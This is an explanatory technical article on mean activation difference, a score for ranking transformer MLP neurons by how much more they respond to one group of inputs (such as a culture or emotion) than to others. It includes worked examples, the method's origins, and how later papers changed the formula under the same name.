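# Mean activation difference: finding the neurons that respond more to one group of inputs than to others

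## What is an MLP neuron, and what does it mean to attribute behaviour to one?

Mean activation difference is a score for ranking the neurons in a neural network. It compares a neuron's average response to one group of inputs with its average response to other groups, and researchers use it to look for neurons tied to a particular culture, emotion or language. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, for example, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) applied it to models that answer questions about pictures, looking for neurons that respond more to questions about one country, such as Ireland, than to questions about others. The score is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

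Here, a neuron is a single number that the model computes separately for each piece of its input. The layout of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, determines where that number comes from.

### From tokens to the MLP block

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and, in models that accept pictures or speech, also pieces of image or sound. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately.

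Both blocks add their results to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

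In its older form, the MLP block multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix to get a wider hidden vector, sets the negative entries of that vector to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width:

output = max(0, xW_1) W_2

Each coordinate of the wide hidden vector is one neuron, identified by its layer and its index within that layer. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

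We look at the hidden layer's coordinates rather than the residual stream's because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. The residual stream's coordinates are no more special than any other directions in it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suspect that this difference explains why they needed about a hundred times fewer coordinates from the hidden layer than from the MLP's output to account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

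### The gated MLP

Most recent models use a gated version of this block, which has two input matrices instead of one. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several gated versions with the older design, cutting the hidden layer by a third so that the extra matrix did not enlarge the model. The version now called SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for the older block (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these blocks more efficient, SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated version, and Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use it.

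The calculation has four steps. With bias terms left out, and in the notation of the culture study by Zhao and colleagues, it runs:

u = xW_u

v = xW_v

g = SiLU(u)

output = (g ⊙ v) W_o

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. So the block computes two different linear maps of the same input, passes one of them through the nonlinear function SiLU, and uses the result to scale the other. (The letters are not standard. *Prox* uses u for the branch that skips the nonlinearity.)

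For a single neuron n this comes down to three weight vectors, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out. One of them yields u_n, another yields v_n, and the third, w_n, is the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The whole block's output is then a sum over neurons, a form that *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, writes out:

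output = Σ_n g_n v_n w_n

Suppose u_n is 2, so that SiLU gives a g_n of about 1.76. If v_n is 3, the neuron adds about 5.28 times w_n to the residual stream. If v_n is −3, it subtracts the same amount, and if v_n is zero, it adds nothing, however large g_n is.

SiLU itself has a short formula, which *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives along with the observation that SiLU is equivalent to a function called Swish with its sharpness setting fixed at 1:

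SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u))

For large positive u, SiLU(u) is close to u, and for very negative u it is close to zero. The denominator is always positive, so SiLU(u) always has the same sign as u. Zhao and colleagues use this to count how often a neuron's gate is positive by checking only the sign of u.

For moderately negative u, though, SiLU is negative, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 near u = −1.28. People often treat SiLU as if it were ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this approximation fails. When u_n is slightly negative, g_n is slightly negative too, and the neuron pushes the residual stream opposite to its usual direction. A method that counts or sums only positive values will miss these contributions.

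### Which number is "the activation"?

An older MLP has one candidate for a neuron's activation, while a gated MLP has two, g_n and the product g_n v_n. Papers differ on which they use.

Studies that compare groups of inputs mostly record the gate. Tang and colleagues call a neuron activated when its gate value exceeds zero. The culture study records g, and so does *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026), which searches for neurons tied to emotions in speech. Researchers who trace how a model arrives at an output, such as Arora and colleagues, tend to use the product. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also uses the product, although it examines vision-language models, as the culture study does. "The activation of neuron n" can therefore refer to different numbers in two papers on the same model.

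The product is a better measure of what a neuron does than the gate value, because the product is what multiplies w_n. A gate value of 1.76 can occur with a large push in either direction or with no push at all, and averaging gate values mixes these cases together.

The gate has its own advantage, because of a symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Reversing the signs of both the weights that yield v_n and the output vector w_n doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, but it reverses the sign of the product. That sign is therefore partly an accident of training, so the share of inputs on which a neuron is positive is well defined for the gate but less meaningful for the product. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the product and avoids this problem by treating each neuron as two, one for its positive values and one for its negative values.

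From here on, "gate activation" means g_n, and "full product" means g_n v_n.

The simplest statistic that one can build on the gate activation is the firing probability, which Tang and colleagues call activation probability. Run the model on a group of inputs, count the tokens on which the neuron's gate activation is above zero, and divide by the number of tokens:

P = K / T

Here K is the number of positive gate activations and T is the group's total number of tokens, excluding padding and other special tokens. If the questions about Ireland contain 20,000 tokens and a neuron's gate is positive on 3,000 of them, its firing probability for Ireland is 0.15. A gate activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 8, which is one reason to want a score that also accounts for magnitude.

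### Three senses of attribution

Attributing a behaviour to a neuron can mean three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. For example, a model might sometimes write in French, and we might suspect that one of its neurons is involved.

The weakest claim is that the neuron is more active when the model processes French than when it processes other languages. Recording activations while the model runs is enough to check this association, but it does not show whether the neuron affects the output. Its v_n may be close to zero on the French tokens, or a later layer may cancel what it adds. The neuron may also be responding to something that accompanies French text, such as accented letters.

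To claim that the output is sensitive to a neuron is to claim that a small change in the neuron's activation would change the output, for instance the score of a French word as the next token. Researchers estimate this with a gradient, the slope of the output score with respect to the activation. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by combining the gradient with the size of the activation. The gradient describes small changes near the current activation, so it may not predict the effect of a large change.

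The most direct claim is that altering the neuron changes the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers intervene on the neuron. They run the model, overwrite the neuron's value partway through, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

Mean activation difference is a neuron's mean positive activation on the target group minus the average of that quantity over the other groups. The calculation doesn't use the model's output, so it can show that a neuron is associated with the target group but not that the neuron affects the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually test the neurons it picks by intervening on them. In the emotion study, Zhao and colleagues did this to establish that the neurons are more than "merely correlational". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about a network's internal features on a six-level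 scale. Showing that a property is present in the activations supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires intervening and measuring how the behaviour changes.

Two interventions recur in this literature, and both multiply gate activations by a fixed number while the model runs, without changing its weights. Deactivation multiplies the gate activation of every selected neuron by 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Steering, as Zhao, Schuller and Sisman use it, multiplies the selected activations by 1 + α, where α is zero or more, so an α of 0.5 makes them 1.5 times as large. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions.

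Zeroing or scaling a neuron has the same effect whether we define its activation as the gate g_n or the full product g_n v_n. Setting g_n to zero also sets g_n v_n to zero, and multiplying g_n by 1.5 multiplies the product by 1.5. The choice of definition does affect which neurons a score selects.

Steering by multiplication enlarges an existing response, so it has little effect on a neuron that is barely active. A gate value of 0.01, for example, only rises to 0.015. If a neuron is rarely near zero in normal use, deactivating it puts the model in a state that seldom or never occurs otherwise, and some of the damage may come from that unusual state. Arora and colleagues raise this concern about zeroing, and in their main tests they use mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over a dataset.

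### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Many neurons respond to several features, which may be unrelated, and this makes behaviour attributed to them harder to interpret. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one feature.

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several features is superposition. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions, and a single neuron ends up carrying parts of several. This does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues list superposition among the core hypotheses of their field, and Shi and colleagues describe another way this can happen. Two neurons have room for two features without overlap, but if the features lie along the diagonals between the neurons' axes, each neuron responds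 to both.

The share of clean neurons seems to depend on the model's size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares separately trained models to find neurons with matching activation patterns. In language models with between 40,000 and 2 million neurons, the number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many matches. The matching neurons became more selective as models grew, but made up a smaller share of all neurons.

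How monosemantic a neuron looks also depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers that researchers train in the hope of getting cleaner units. The neurons were about as monosemantic as the transcoder features when judged by their very strongest activations, but noticeably less so over the full range of activation strengths. This matters for any score built from averages, because a mean positive activation includes every value above zero, however weak. A neuron that responds to rugby and to green hillsides could score high for Ireland without representing Ireland.

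## How is the mean activation difference computed?

In the first version of their culture study, from October 2025, Zhao and colleagues compute the mean activation difference by running a model on labelled questions, recording its gate activations, and comparing the averages between groups. Later versions use the same name for a formula based on firing probabilities.

### From labelled questions to three totals

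The questions come from CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each question is labelled with one of 39 country-language pairs, such as Ireland and Irish. Zhao and colleagues combined the pairs for India into one group, and did the same for Indonesia and for the Spanish-speaking countries, which left 25 groups. They used the benchmark's English translations throughout, because otherwise a neuron that responds to Japanese text could be mistaken for one that responds to Japan. They found neurons with about half of the questions and tested them with the other half.

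The model first answers every question in the half set aside for finding neurons. It must write out the text of one of four options. If it mentions several, the last one counts as its answer, and an output that matches none of them counts as wrong. Only the questions the model answers correctly are kept.

For these questions, Zhao and colleagues record the gate activation of every MLP neuron in the language decoder, the part of the model that produces text, at every valid token. They mask out padding and special markers, such as those for the start and end of an image, but keep the tokens that represent the image and the words.

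The recordings reduce to three totals for each group. K, the count of positive gate activations, and T, the count of valid tokens, are the two behind the firing probability P = K / T. The third total is new:

S = the sum of the positive gate activations

K and S differ from neuron to neuron, while T is the same for all of them. All three are running sums, so the individual activations don't need to be stored. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the three models in the study, has about 530,000 MLP neurons in its decoder, so a group with 20,000 tokens would produce more than 10 billion activations. The running sums for all 25 groups come to about 27 million numbers.

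Dividing S by T gives the mean positive activation:

M = S / T

The denominator of M is T, the number of all valid tokens, including those on which the neuron does not fire. A token with a negative gate activation adds nothing to S but still counts in T.

P and M are averages over tokens rather than questions, so long inputs affect them more than short ones, and a type of token that makes up most of the input affects them most. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, looked for neurons tied to a model's judgement of whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. When they gave the model both a recording and its transcript, the transcript had about a fifth as many tokens as the audio. They therefore also computed their statistics separately for audio and transcript tokens, and for a random sample of audio tokens equal in number to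 the transcript's. The culture study pools image and text tokens, so a neuron's M for Ireland may mostly reflect how it responds to Irish pictures.

### The score and the ranking

Take n groups and call one of them, c, the target. In symbols, a neuron's mean activation difference for c is:

MAD_c = M_c − (sum of M over the other groups) / (n − 1)

The result is positive if the neuron's mean positive activation is higher on the target than on average across the others, and negative if it is lower.

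To find the neurons for Ireland, one computes this score for every neuron with Ireland as the target, discards neurons that fire too rarely (the activity gate), and ranks the rest from highest to lowest. The ranking covers all layers together, so a layer may supply many of the selected neurons or none. Zhao and colleagues keep the top r per cent of all MLP neurons, with r = 1, which is about 5,300 neurons per culture in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One then repeats the procedure for each of the other cultures.

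Two tie-break rules determine the order of neurons with equal scores. They should seldom matter near the top of the list, because S is a sum of many decimal numbers and two neurons will rarely have exactly the same value. They matter more in a ranking by firing probability, P. With 20,000 tokens, P can take only 20,001 values, so many of the 530,000 neurons must tie.

Because the method selects a fixed percentage of neurons, it returns 5,300 neurons for any set of labels, including meaningless ones. If we sorted the questions into groups at random, some neurons would still have the largest differences, so the number of neurons selected is not evidence that a model has culture-sensitive neurons. In the cognitive-impairment study, Zhao and colleagues checked for this problem by shuffling the labels, though they used ConAct, an alternative selection method based on firing probabilities. The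 true labels gave larger total gaps between the groups than any of the shuffled ones, but ConAct still selected some of the same neurons when the labels were shuffled.

### Frequency times strength

M can be split into two factors. For any neuron that fires at least once,

M = S / T = (K / T) × (S / K) = P × (mean size of the activation when the neuron fires)

So M depends on both how often a neuron fires and how strongly. A neuron that fires on 40 per cent of tokens at a strength of 1 has an M of 0.4, and so does one that fires on 4 per cent of tokens at a strength of 10.

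A neuron may score high on the difference in M because it fires more often on the target group, more strongly there, or both. Suppose a neuron fires on half of the tokens in every group, at a strength of 0.9 on the target and 0.5 elsewhere. Its M is 0.45 on the target and 0.25 on the others, which gives a score of 0.20. A selector that uses only firing probabilities would find no difference. Sensitivity to firing strength is the main reason to use M, but it also causes the method's main weakness, since a few very strong activations can give a high score to a neuron that almost never fires.

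### Comparing with the others or with the overall mean

One could also compare the target with the mean over all groups, the target included. This turns out to give the same ranking. Write M̄ for the mean over all n groups. The values for the other groups then add up to nM̄ − M_c, and so

MAD_c = M_c − (nM̄ − M_c) / (n − 1)

= (n / (n − 1)) × (M_c − M̄)

The factor n/(n − 1) is positive and the same for every neuron, so it scales the scores without changing their order. It is 1.5 with three groups and about 1.04 with 25. A cut-off score would have to change with the formula, but a rule that keeps the top 1 per cent selects the same neurons with either formula.

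A neuron's scores for all the groups also add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. No neuron can therefore score high for every group, but a neuron can score above zero for several, so the same one can appear on the lists for two cultures. With only two groups, a neuron's scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the ranking for one group is the reverse of the ranking for the other.

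### A worked example

In this example, groups A, B and C have 1,000 valid tokens each, and A is the target. The table shows five neurons, each of which always fires at the same strength. The second column gives the number of tokens on which the neuron fires in A, B and C.

| Neuron | Tokens with firing (A, B, C) | Strength | M on A | M on B | M on C | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600, 200, 200 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
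| 2 | 20, 0, 0 | 15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 900, 900, 900 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 600, 600, 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 100, 600, 600 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.25 |

For neuron 1, S on group A is 600 × 0.5 = 300, so M is 300/1,000 = 0.30. On B and C, S is 200 × 0.5 = 100 each, so M is 0.10 for both. The score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The other formula gives the same result. The mean of M over all three groups is 0.167, group A's deviation from it is 0.133, and 1.5 times that is 0.20.

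Neuron 3 has by far the highest M on A, but it is just as active on the other inputs, so the subtraction gives it a score of zero. Ranking by M alone would put neurons like this one first.

Neuron 5 is unusually quiet on A. Its signed score for A is −0.25, which puts it at the bottom of the list, although a model could in principle use the absence of a signal as information. The neuron scores 0.125 for B and 0.125 for C, so its three scores sum to zero.

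Neuron 2 ranks first, but it does not fire on 98 per cent of the target's tokens. Its whole score comes from 20 tokens at a strength of 15, and these might all be the same word. Most people looking for a neuron that responds to group A in general would prefer neuron 1, which fires on 60 per cent of A's tokens and 20 per cent of the others'. The activity gate is meant to remove neurons like neuron 2.

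### The choice of comparison groups

A neuron's score for Ireland depends on which other groups Ireland is compared with. For example, neuron 4 responds equally to A and B. If B were missing from the data, neuron 4's score for A would rise from 0.15 to 0.30, ahead of neuron 1 and level with neuron 2. If C were missing instead, its score for A would fall to zero.

Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there were 25 groups, as in the culture study, and neuron 4 still responded only to A and B. Its average over the 24 groups other than A would be 0.30/24, or 0.0125, so its score for A would be 0.2875, close to the 0.30 it would get if it responded to A alone. Because one high activation barely changes an average over many groups, the score is better at removing neurons that respond to everything than neurons shared by two or three related cultures.

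The choice of groups also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues treat the seven Spanish-speaking countries as one group but keep the two Ethiopian sets, Amharic and Oromo, apart. If a neuron responds to Ethiopian scenes in general, its activation on one set therefore reduces its difference for the other, though only by a twenty-fourth of that activation. Pooling reduces the difference for a neuron that responds to just one member of the pool. Mexico, for example, supplies 161 of the 1,027 Spanish-group questions used to find neurons. If a neuron has an M of 0.30 on the Mexican questions and zero on the rest, its M for the whole group is only about 0.05, assuming that the questions are equally long and the model answers equal shares of them correctly. The method would therefore probably not select a neuron that responds only to Mexico.

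Each comparison group also has the same weight, whatever its size. The formula computes M within each group before averaging, so the 101 Japanese questions count as much as the 1,027 Spanish ones. Pooling all non-target tokens and taking one mean would give larger groups more weight. In the worked example, both methods give the same result because the groups are the same size. But if B had 9,000 tokens instead of 1,000, with neuron 4 still firing on 60 per cent of them, the pooled mean over B and C would be 0.27, and the neuron's score for A would drop from 0.15 to 0.03 only because B had more tokens.

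Equal weights seem the better choice here, since the number of questions per country in CVQA is unrelated to how similar the countries are. However, they make a noisy estimate from a small group count as much as a reliable one from a large group. An error in one of the 24 comparison groups has little effect on the score, but an error in the target's own M changes it by the full amount, so noise from a small group matters most when that group is the target.

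### Why keep only correct answers?

Zhao and colleagues use the filter to reduce noise from activations that accompany failures. For example, when a model gets a question about an Irish sport wrong, it may not have recognised the sport, so we may learn little from its activations about how it handles Irish culture. They use the same filter in the emotion study for much the same reason.

The filter is weaker than it looks because a model can also be right by luck. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39 of the 101 Japanese questions correctly. If it was able to answer some of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, about 21 of those 39 correct answers were guesses. By the same estimate, only about 14 of its 99 correct answers on Brazil were guesses. Models don't guess quite at random, so these figures are rough, but the filter probably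 works worst for the cultures whose questions a model is least able to answer.

Pangea-7B, a model trained to cover many languages and cultures, is the extreme case. It got 22 of the 101 Japanese questions right (21.8 per cent), which is below chance. Zhao and colleagues note that it had too few correct answers for Japan. There is also little reason to think that the 22 remaining correct answers were due to anything but chance.

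The same model had about 496 correct answers for the pooled Spanish group, so one odd question affects that group's scores much less than Japan's. If a neuron's mean positive activation is 5 on one question and zero on all the others, and the questions are equally long, its M is about 0.23 for Japan and 0.01 for the Spanish group. In the worked example, 0.23 would be higher than neuron 1's score. Since the method picks the highest scores out of half a million, it will tend to select neurons that score high because of a single question when the group is small.

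The emotion study limits this problem by using the same number of correct answers for every emotion, based on the emotion with the fewest. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional speech, Zhao and colleagues had at least 360 correct answers per model for anger but only a little over 200 for happiness, so they used 200 for each emotion. This discards data, but it prevents a shortage of examples from making one emotion's average much less reliable than another's.

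A stricter filter can remove recordings that the model classified correctly by guessing. In the cognitive-impairment study, Zhao and colleagues present every recording to the model twice, with the two answer options in opposite orders. They keep a recording only if the model is right both times and puts at least 0.1 more probability on the correct answer than on the wrong one. A model that always picks the first option fails this test on every recording. They then draw 15 recordings per class and drop any combination of model and input type that doesn't have enough.

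Filtering leaves a much smaller pool. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received both speech and transcript, only 24 of 152 recordings of healthy speakers and 16 of 145 recordings of impaired speakers passed. Small pools can also differ by chance. Over all 297 recordings, impaired and healthy speakers differed in speech rate by 0.47 standard deviations and barely differed in the length of their recordings. Within the pools of 15, the differences reached 1.38 standard deviations for speech rate and 0.96 for length. Any selector that compares two such pools may choose neurons that respond to slow speech or long recordings.

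The number of correct answers needed is not settled. In the emotion study, Zhao and colleagues found that switching off neurons selected from a small pool of examples had about as much effect as switching off neurons selected from hundreds. In the cognitive-impairment study, pools of 5 or 10 recordings per class generally gave weaker effects than pools of 15, and in a few cases the effect changed direction. Both tests used ConAct, which depends only on how often neurons fire. One extra token can change a firing probability by at most 1/T, but it can change M by any amount, depending on how strongly the neuron fires. The mean activation difference may therefore need more data than either test suggests.

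The filter also partly determines which neurons are selected. When Zhao and colleagues selected neurons from unfiltered recordings, using only the speakers' diagnoses, they recovered some of the neurons from the filtered pool. The overlap was smaller for recordings that the model got wrong or got right with little confidence. A list made from correct answers therefore describes how a model processes a group when it succeeds, and may miss neurons that are active when the model mistakes a picture of Japan for one of China.

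## Where did the method come from, and why do papers compute it differently?

The culture study and the emotion study both credit the mean activation difference to two 2018 papers on neurons in translation models, but none of the ranking methods in those papers subtracts one group's average activation from another's. The name had no fixed formula, and by March 2026 papers with the same lead author had used it for two different calculations.

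### The two papers that get the credit

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to find important neurons without labelled data. They reasoned that separately trained models learn similar properties, so an important neuron in one model should have counterparts in the others. To test this they trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English, and ranked the neurons in each model by how closely neurons elsewhere tracked them. Their simplest ranking, MaxCorr, gives a neuron x the strongest correlation that it has with any neuron y in any other model:

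MaxCorr(x) = max |ρ(x, y)|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two neurons' activations over the words of a text. A second ranking favors neurons that have a good match in every other model, a third is based on how well a neuron can be predicted from another model's whole hidden state, and a fourth ranks directions instead of neurons. None of these rankings requires groups of inputs.

The rankings found neurons that translation depends on. In an English-Spanish model with 500 neurons in the layer studied, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3 points.

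Bau and colleagues use group averages to describe neurons, but not to rank them. They report how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the word's position in the sentence explains. This share is large when the neuron's average activation differs a lot between positions and its activation varies little within each. It was 92 per cent for the top neuron on the MaxCorr list.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, come closer, because one of their two methods starts from labels. They take words labelled with a property, such as part of speech, and record the model's hidden state for each word. They then train a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from the activations, and rank the neurons for a label by the absolute size of their weights in the classifier. Two penalties keep the weights in check. One pushes most of them to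 zero, and the other keeps correlated neurons together, so that the classifier doesn't pick one and ignore the rest. (Their other method, like MaxCorr, looks for correlated neurons across models.)

A classifier fits all the neurons at once, so a neuron's weight is not the same as its difference in means. Suppose two neurons are both far more active on verbs and carry the same information. Each has a large difference in means, but either one is enough for the classifier, which may divide the weight between them. A neuron with no difference in means can get a large weight if it helps to cancel noise in another neuron.

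Both papers also studied a different kind of neuron: a coordinate of the hidden state in an LSTM, an architecture older than the transformer. These coordinates can be negative as well as positive. For example, Bau and colleagues show a neuron that is positive inside parentheses and negative outside them. Its mean positive activation would capture only its behaviour inside parentheses.

### Closer relatives

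The class selectivity index is a better candidate for an ancestor. Morcos and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, a study of image classifiers, and modelled it on measures from neuroscience. It compares a unit's mean activation on the class where that mean is highest, μ_max, with the average of its means on all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

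The numerator is the mean activation difference for the class with the unit's highest mean activation. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of overall strength and, when activations cannot be negative, keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the worked example, neuron 1 gets 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. Neuron 2, which fires only on 20 tokens of group A, gets the maximum of 1, and would still get 1 if those activations were a thousand times weaker. Dalvi and colleagues cite the same paper for a different reason, which is that it cast doubt on whether individual units matter much.

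Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons directly by differences between class means. They call the method probeless because it doesn't require training a classifier, or probe. Write q(z) for a neuron's mean activation on inputs with the label z. The score adds up the absolute differences over all pairs of labels:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

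This gives each neuron one score for the whole set of labels, whereas the mean activation difference gives it one per group. If we use M for q and count each pair once, neurons 2 and 4 of the worked example tie for first place at 0.6, so r does not distinguish neuron 2, which responds only to A, from neuron 4, which does not respond to C. The score can find neurons that respond differently to different cultures, but it can't show which neurons respond more to Ireland than to other cultures. A revised version of the emotion study lists this paper in its references.

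*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) applies nearly the same subtraction to image-recognition networks. Its groups are photographs of faces, sorted into 126 combinations of race, age and gender. For each group, Krug and Stober average the activations in a layer and subtract the mean over all the photographs, keeping the sign. They call the result a neuron activation profile and draw it as a coloured map instead of using it to select neurons. Their overall mean pools the photographs, so larger groups count for more. The groups ranged from 22 to 2,972 photographs, so Krug and Stober capped each at 640.

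The mean activation difference also works for units other than neurons, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature for a language by its mean activation on text in that language, minus the average of its means on the other languages. The definition is simpler for these features because they are normally zero or positive, so the plain mean equals the mean positive activation.

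All these methods compare averages between groups, an idea simple enough that different people could have come up with it independently. The methods differ in what they average, what they compare it with, and whether they keep the sign of the difference. Papers that use the name "mean activation difference" differ in the same ways.

### Two formulas under one name

The October 2025 version of the culture study contrasts M between groups, keeps the sign, and applies an activity gate. The version that Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, keeps the name and the credit to the two translation papers but defines the score from firing probabilities. With P̄ as the mean of P over all n groups, the target included, the score for group c is:

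score_c = |P_c − P̄|

In this version, Zhao and colleagues describe recording only the number of positive gate activations, K, and the number of tokens, T. They no longer include the sum S, which is needed to compute M. They don't state an activity gate for this score, although they describe one for a competing selector.

The first version of the emotion study, from January 2026, uses the signed contrast of M, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a score that takes in magnitude. They state no gate. A sequel on models that generate speech, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), followed two months later. The researchers ask a model to repeat a sentence in a different emotion and look for neurons tied to the requested emotion. They expand MAD as "Mean Activation Deviation" and use the formula with firing probabilities,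 explaining that it favours neurons whose firing differs from their average "in either direction".

| Paper | Averages | Compared with | Sign | Activity gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture study, October 2025 | M | Mean of the other groups | Kept | Yes |
| Emotion study, January 2026 | M | Mean of the other groups | Kept | None stated |
| Culture study, March 2026 | P | Mean of all groups | Dropped | None stated |
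| Speech-generation study, March 2026 | P | Mean of all groups | Dropped | None stated |

"Deviation" is the better word for the later formula. Averaging a neuron's scores from that formula over all the groups gives the mean absolute deviation of its firing probabilities, which statisticians also abbreviate as MAD.

Comparing a group with all groups instead of with the other groups doesn't change a ranking. The algebra that showed this for M also holds for P, with or without absolute values. So the changes that matter are taking the absolute value, using P instead of M, and omitting the gate.

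### What the later formula does to the worked example

The table shows the scores from both formulas for the five neurons in the worked example, with A as the target. The October 2025 scores are from before the gate is applied. The fourth column uses firing probabilities but keeps the sign, to show the effect of each change separately.

| Neuron | P on A, B, C | October 2025 score | P_A − P̄ | Later score |
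|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.60, 0 | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.333 | 0.333 |

Neuron 5, which fires unusually rarely on A, moves from last place to first in the list of neurons for A. Its firing probability on A is 0.10 and its mean over the three groups is 0.433, so the difference is −0.333, and taking the absolute value makes this the highest score in the table. The absolute value alone causes the move, since neuron 5 is still last when the sign is kept (fourth column).

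Such neurons may still matter to the model, but the interventions in these studies are poorly suited to them. Deactivating neuron 5 removes its activity from 60 per cent of the tokens in B and C but only 10 per cent of those in A, so it should do more damage to B and C, even though the neuron was selected for A. Multiplying its activations would do little on A, where it is mostly off. In the speech-generation study, Zhao and colleagues also try adding a constant to the selected gate activations and keeping them above a minimum. If low activation marks the target emotion, both interventions move the neuron's activation in the wrong direction.

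With only two groups, the later formula can't identify which neurons respond more to one group than to the other. For each neuron, P̄ lies halfway between its firing probabilities on the two groups, so both probabilities are equally far from P̄ and the groups get identical lists instead of opposite ones.

The change from M to P affects neuron 2 most clearly. It drops from first place to fourth, because firing on 2 per cent of the tokens counts as 0.02, however strong the activations are. P cannot exceed 1, and a neuron that fires on at most 2 per cent of each group's tokens cannot score above 0.02. The later formula therefore limits the scores of neurons that rarely fire, which is part of what the activity gate is for.

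Firing probability ignores how strongly a neuron fires, and for most neurons it differs little between groups. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each neuron's firing probability across the 25 cultures, which averaged only about 0.015 over all neurons. A typical neuron's firing probability for a culture is therefore within a percentage point or two of its mean, and the selector has to find the neurons that vary more.

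### Which formula produced the published results?

The culture study's table of deactivation results has the same MAD figures for all three models in the October 2025 version and the published one, even though the definition of MAD changed between them. The two formulas differ on neurons 2 and 5, and across half a million neurons they would produce different lists. Switching off different neurons would almost certainly change at least some of the results. So at least one version of the paper describes a formula that did not produce its figures.

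The evidence favours the firing-probability formula, though not decisively. Zhao and colleagues list reliance on "activation-frequency summaries" among the culture study's limitations, and they already did so in the October version, where the stated formula also used strength. They could be loosely describing the selectors as a whole, since the others use only frequencies. In the speech-generation study, they say more explicitly that their "implementation" computes the absolute deviation of P, even though they also stored other activation statistics. If they built that code on the culture study's code, the published version of the culture study would be a correction of its text. But that link between the projects is a guess, and a description of the later code does not establish what the earlier code did.

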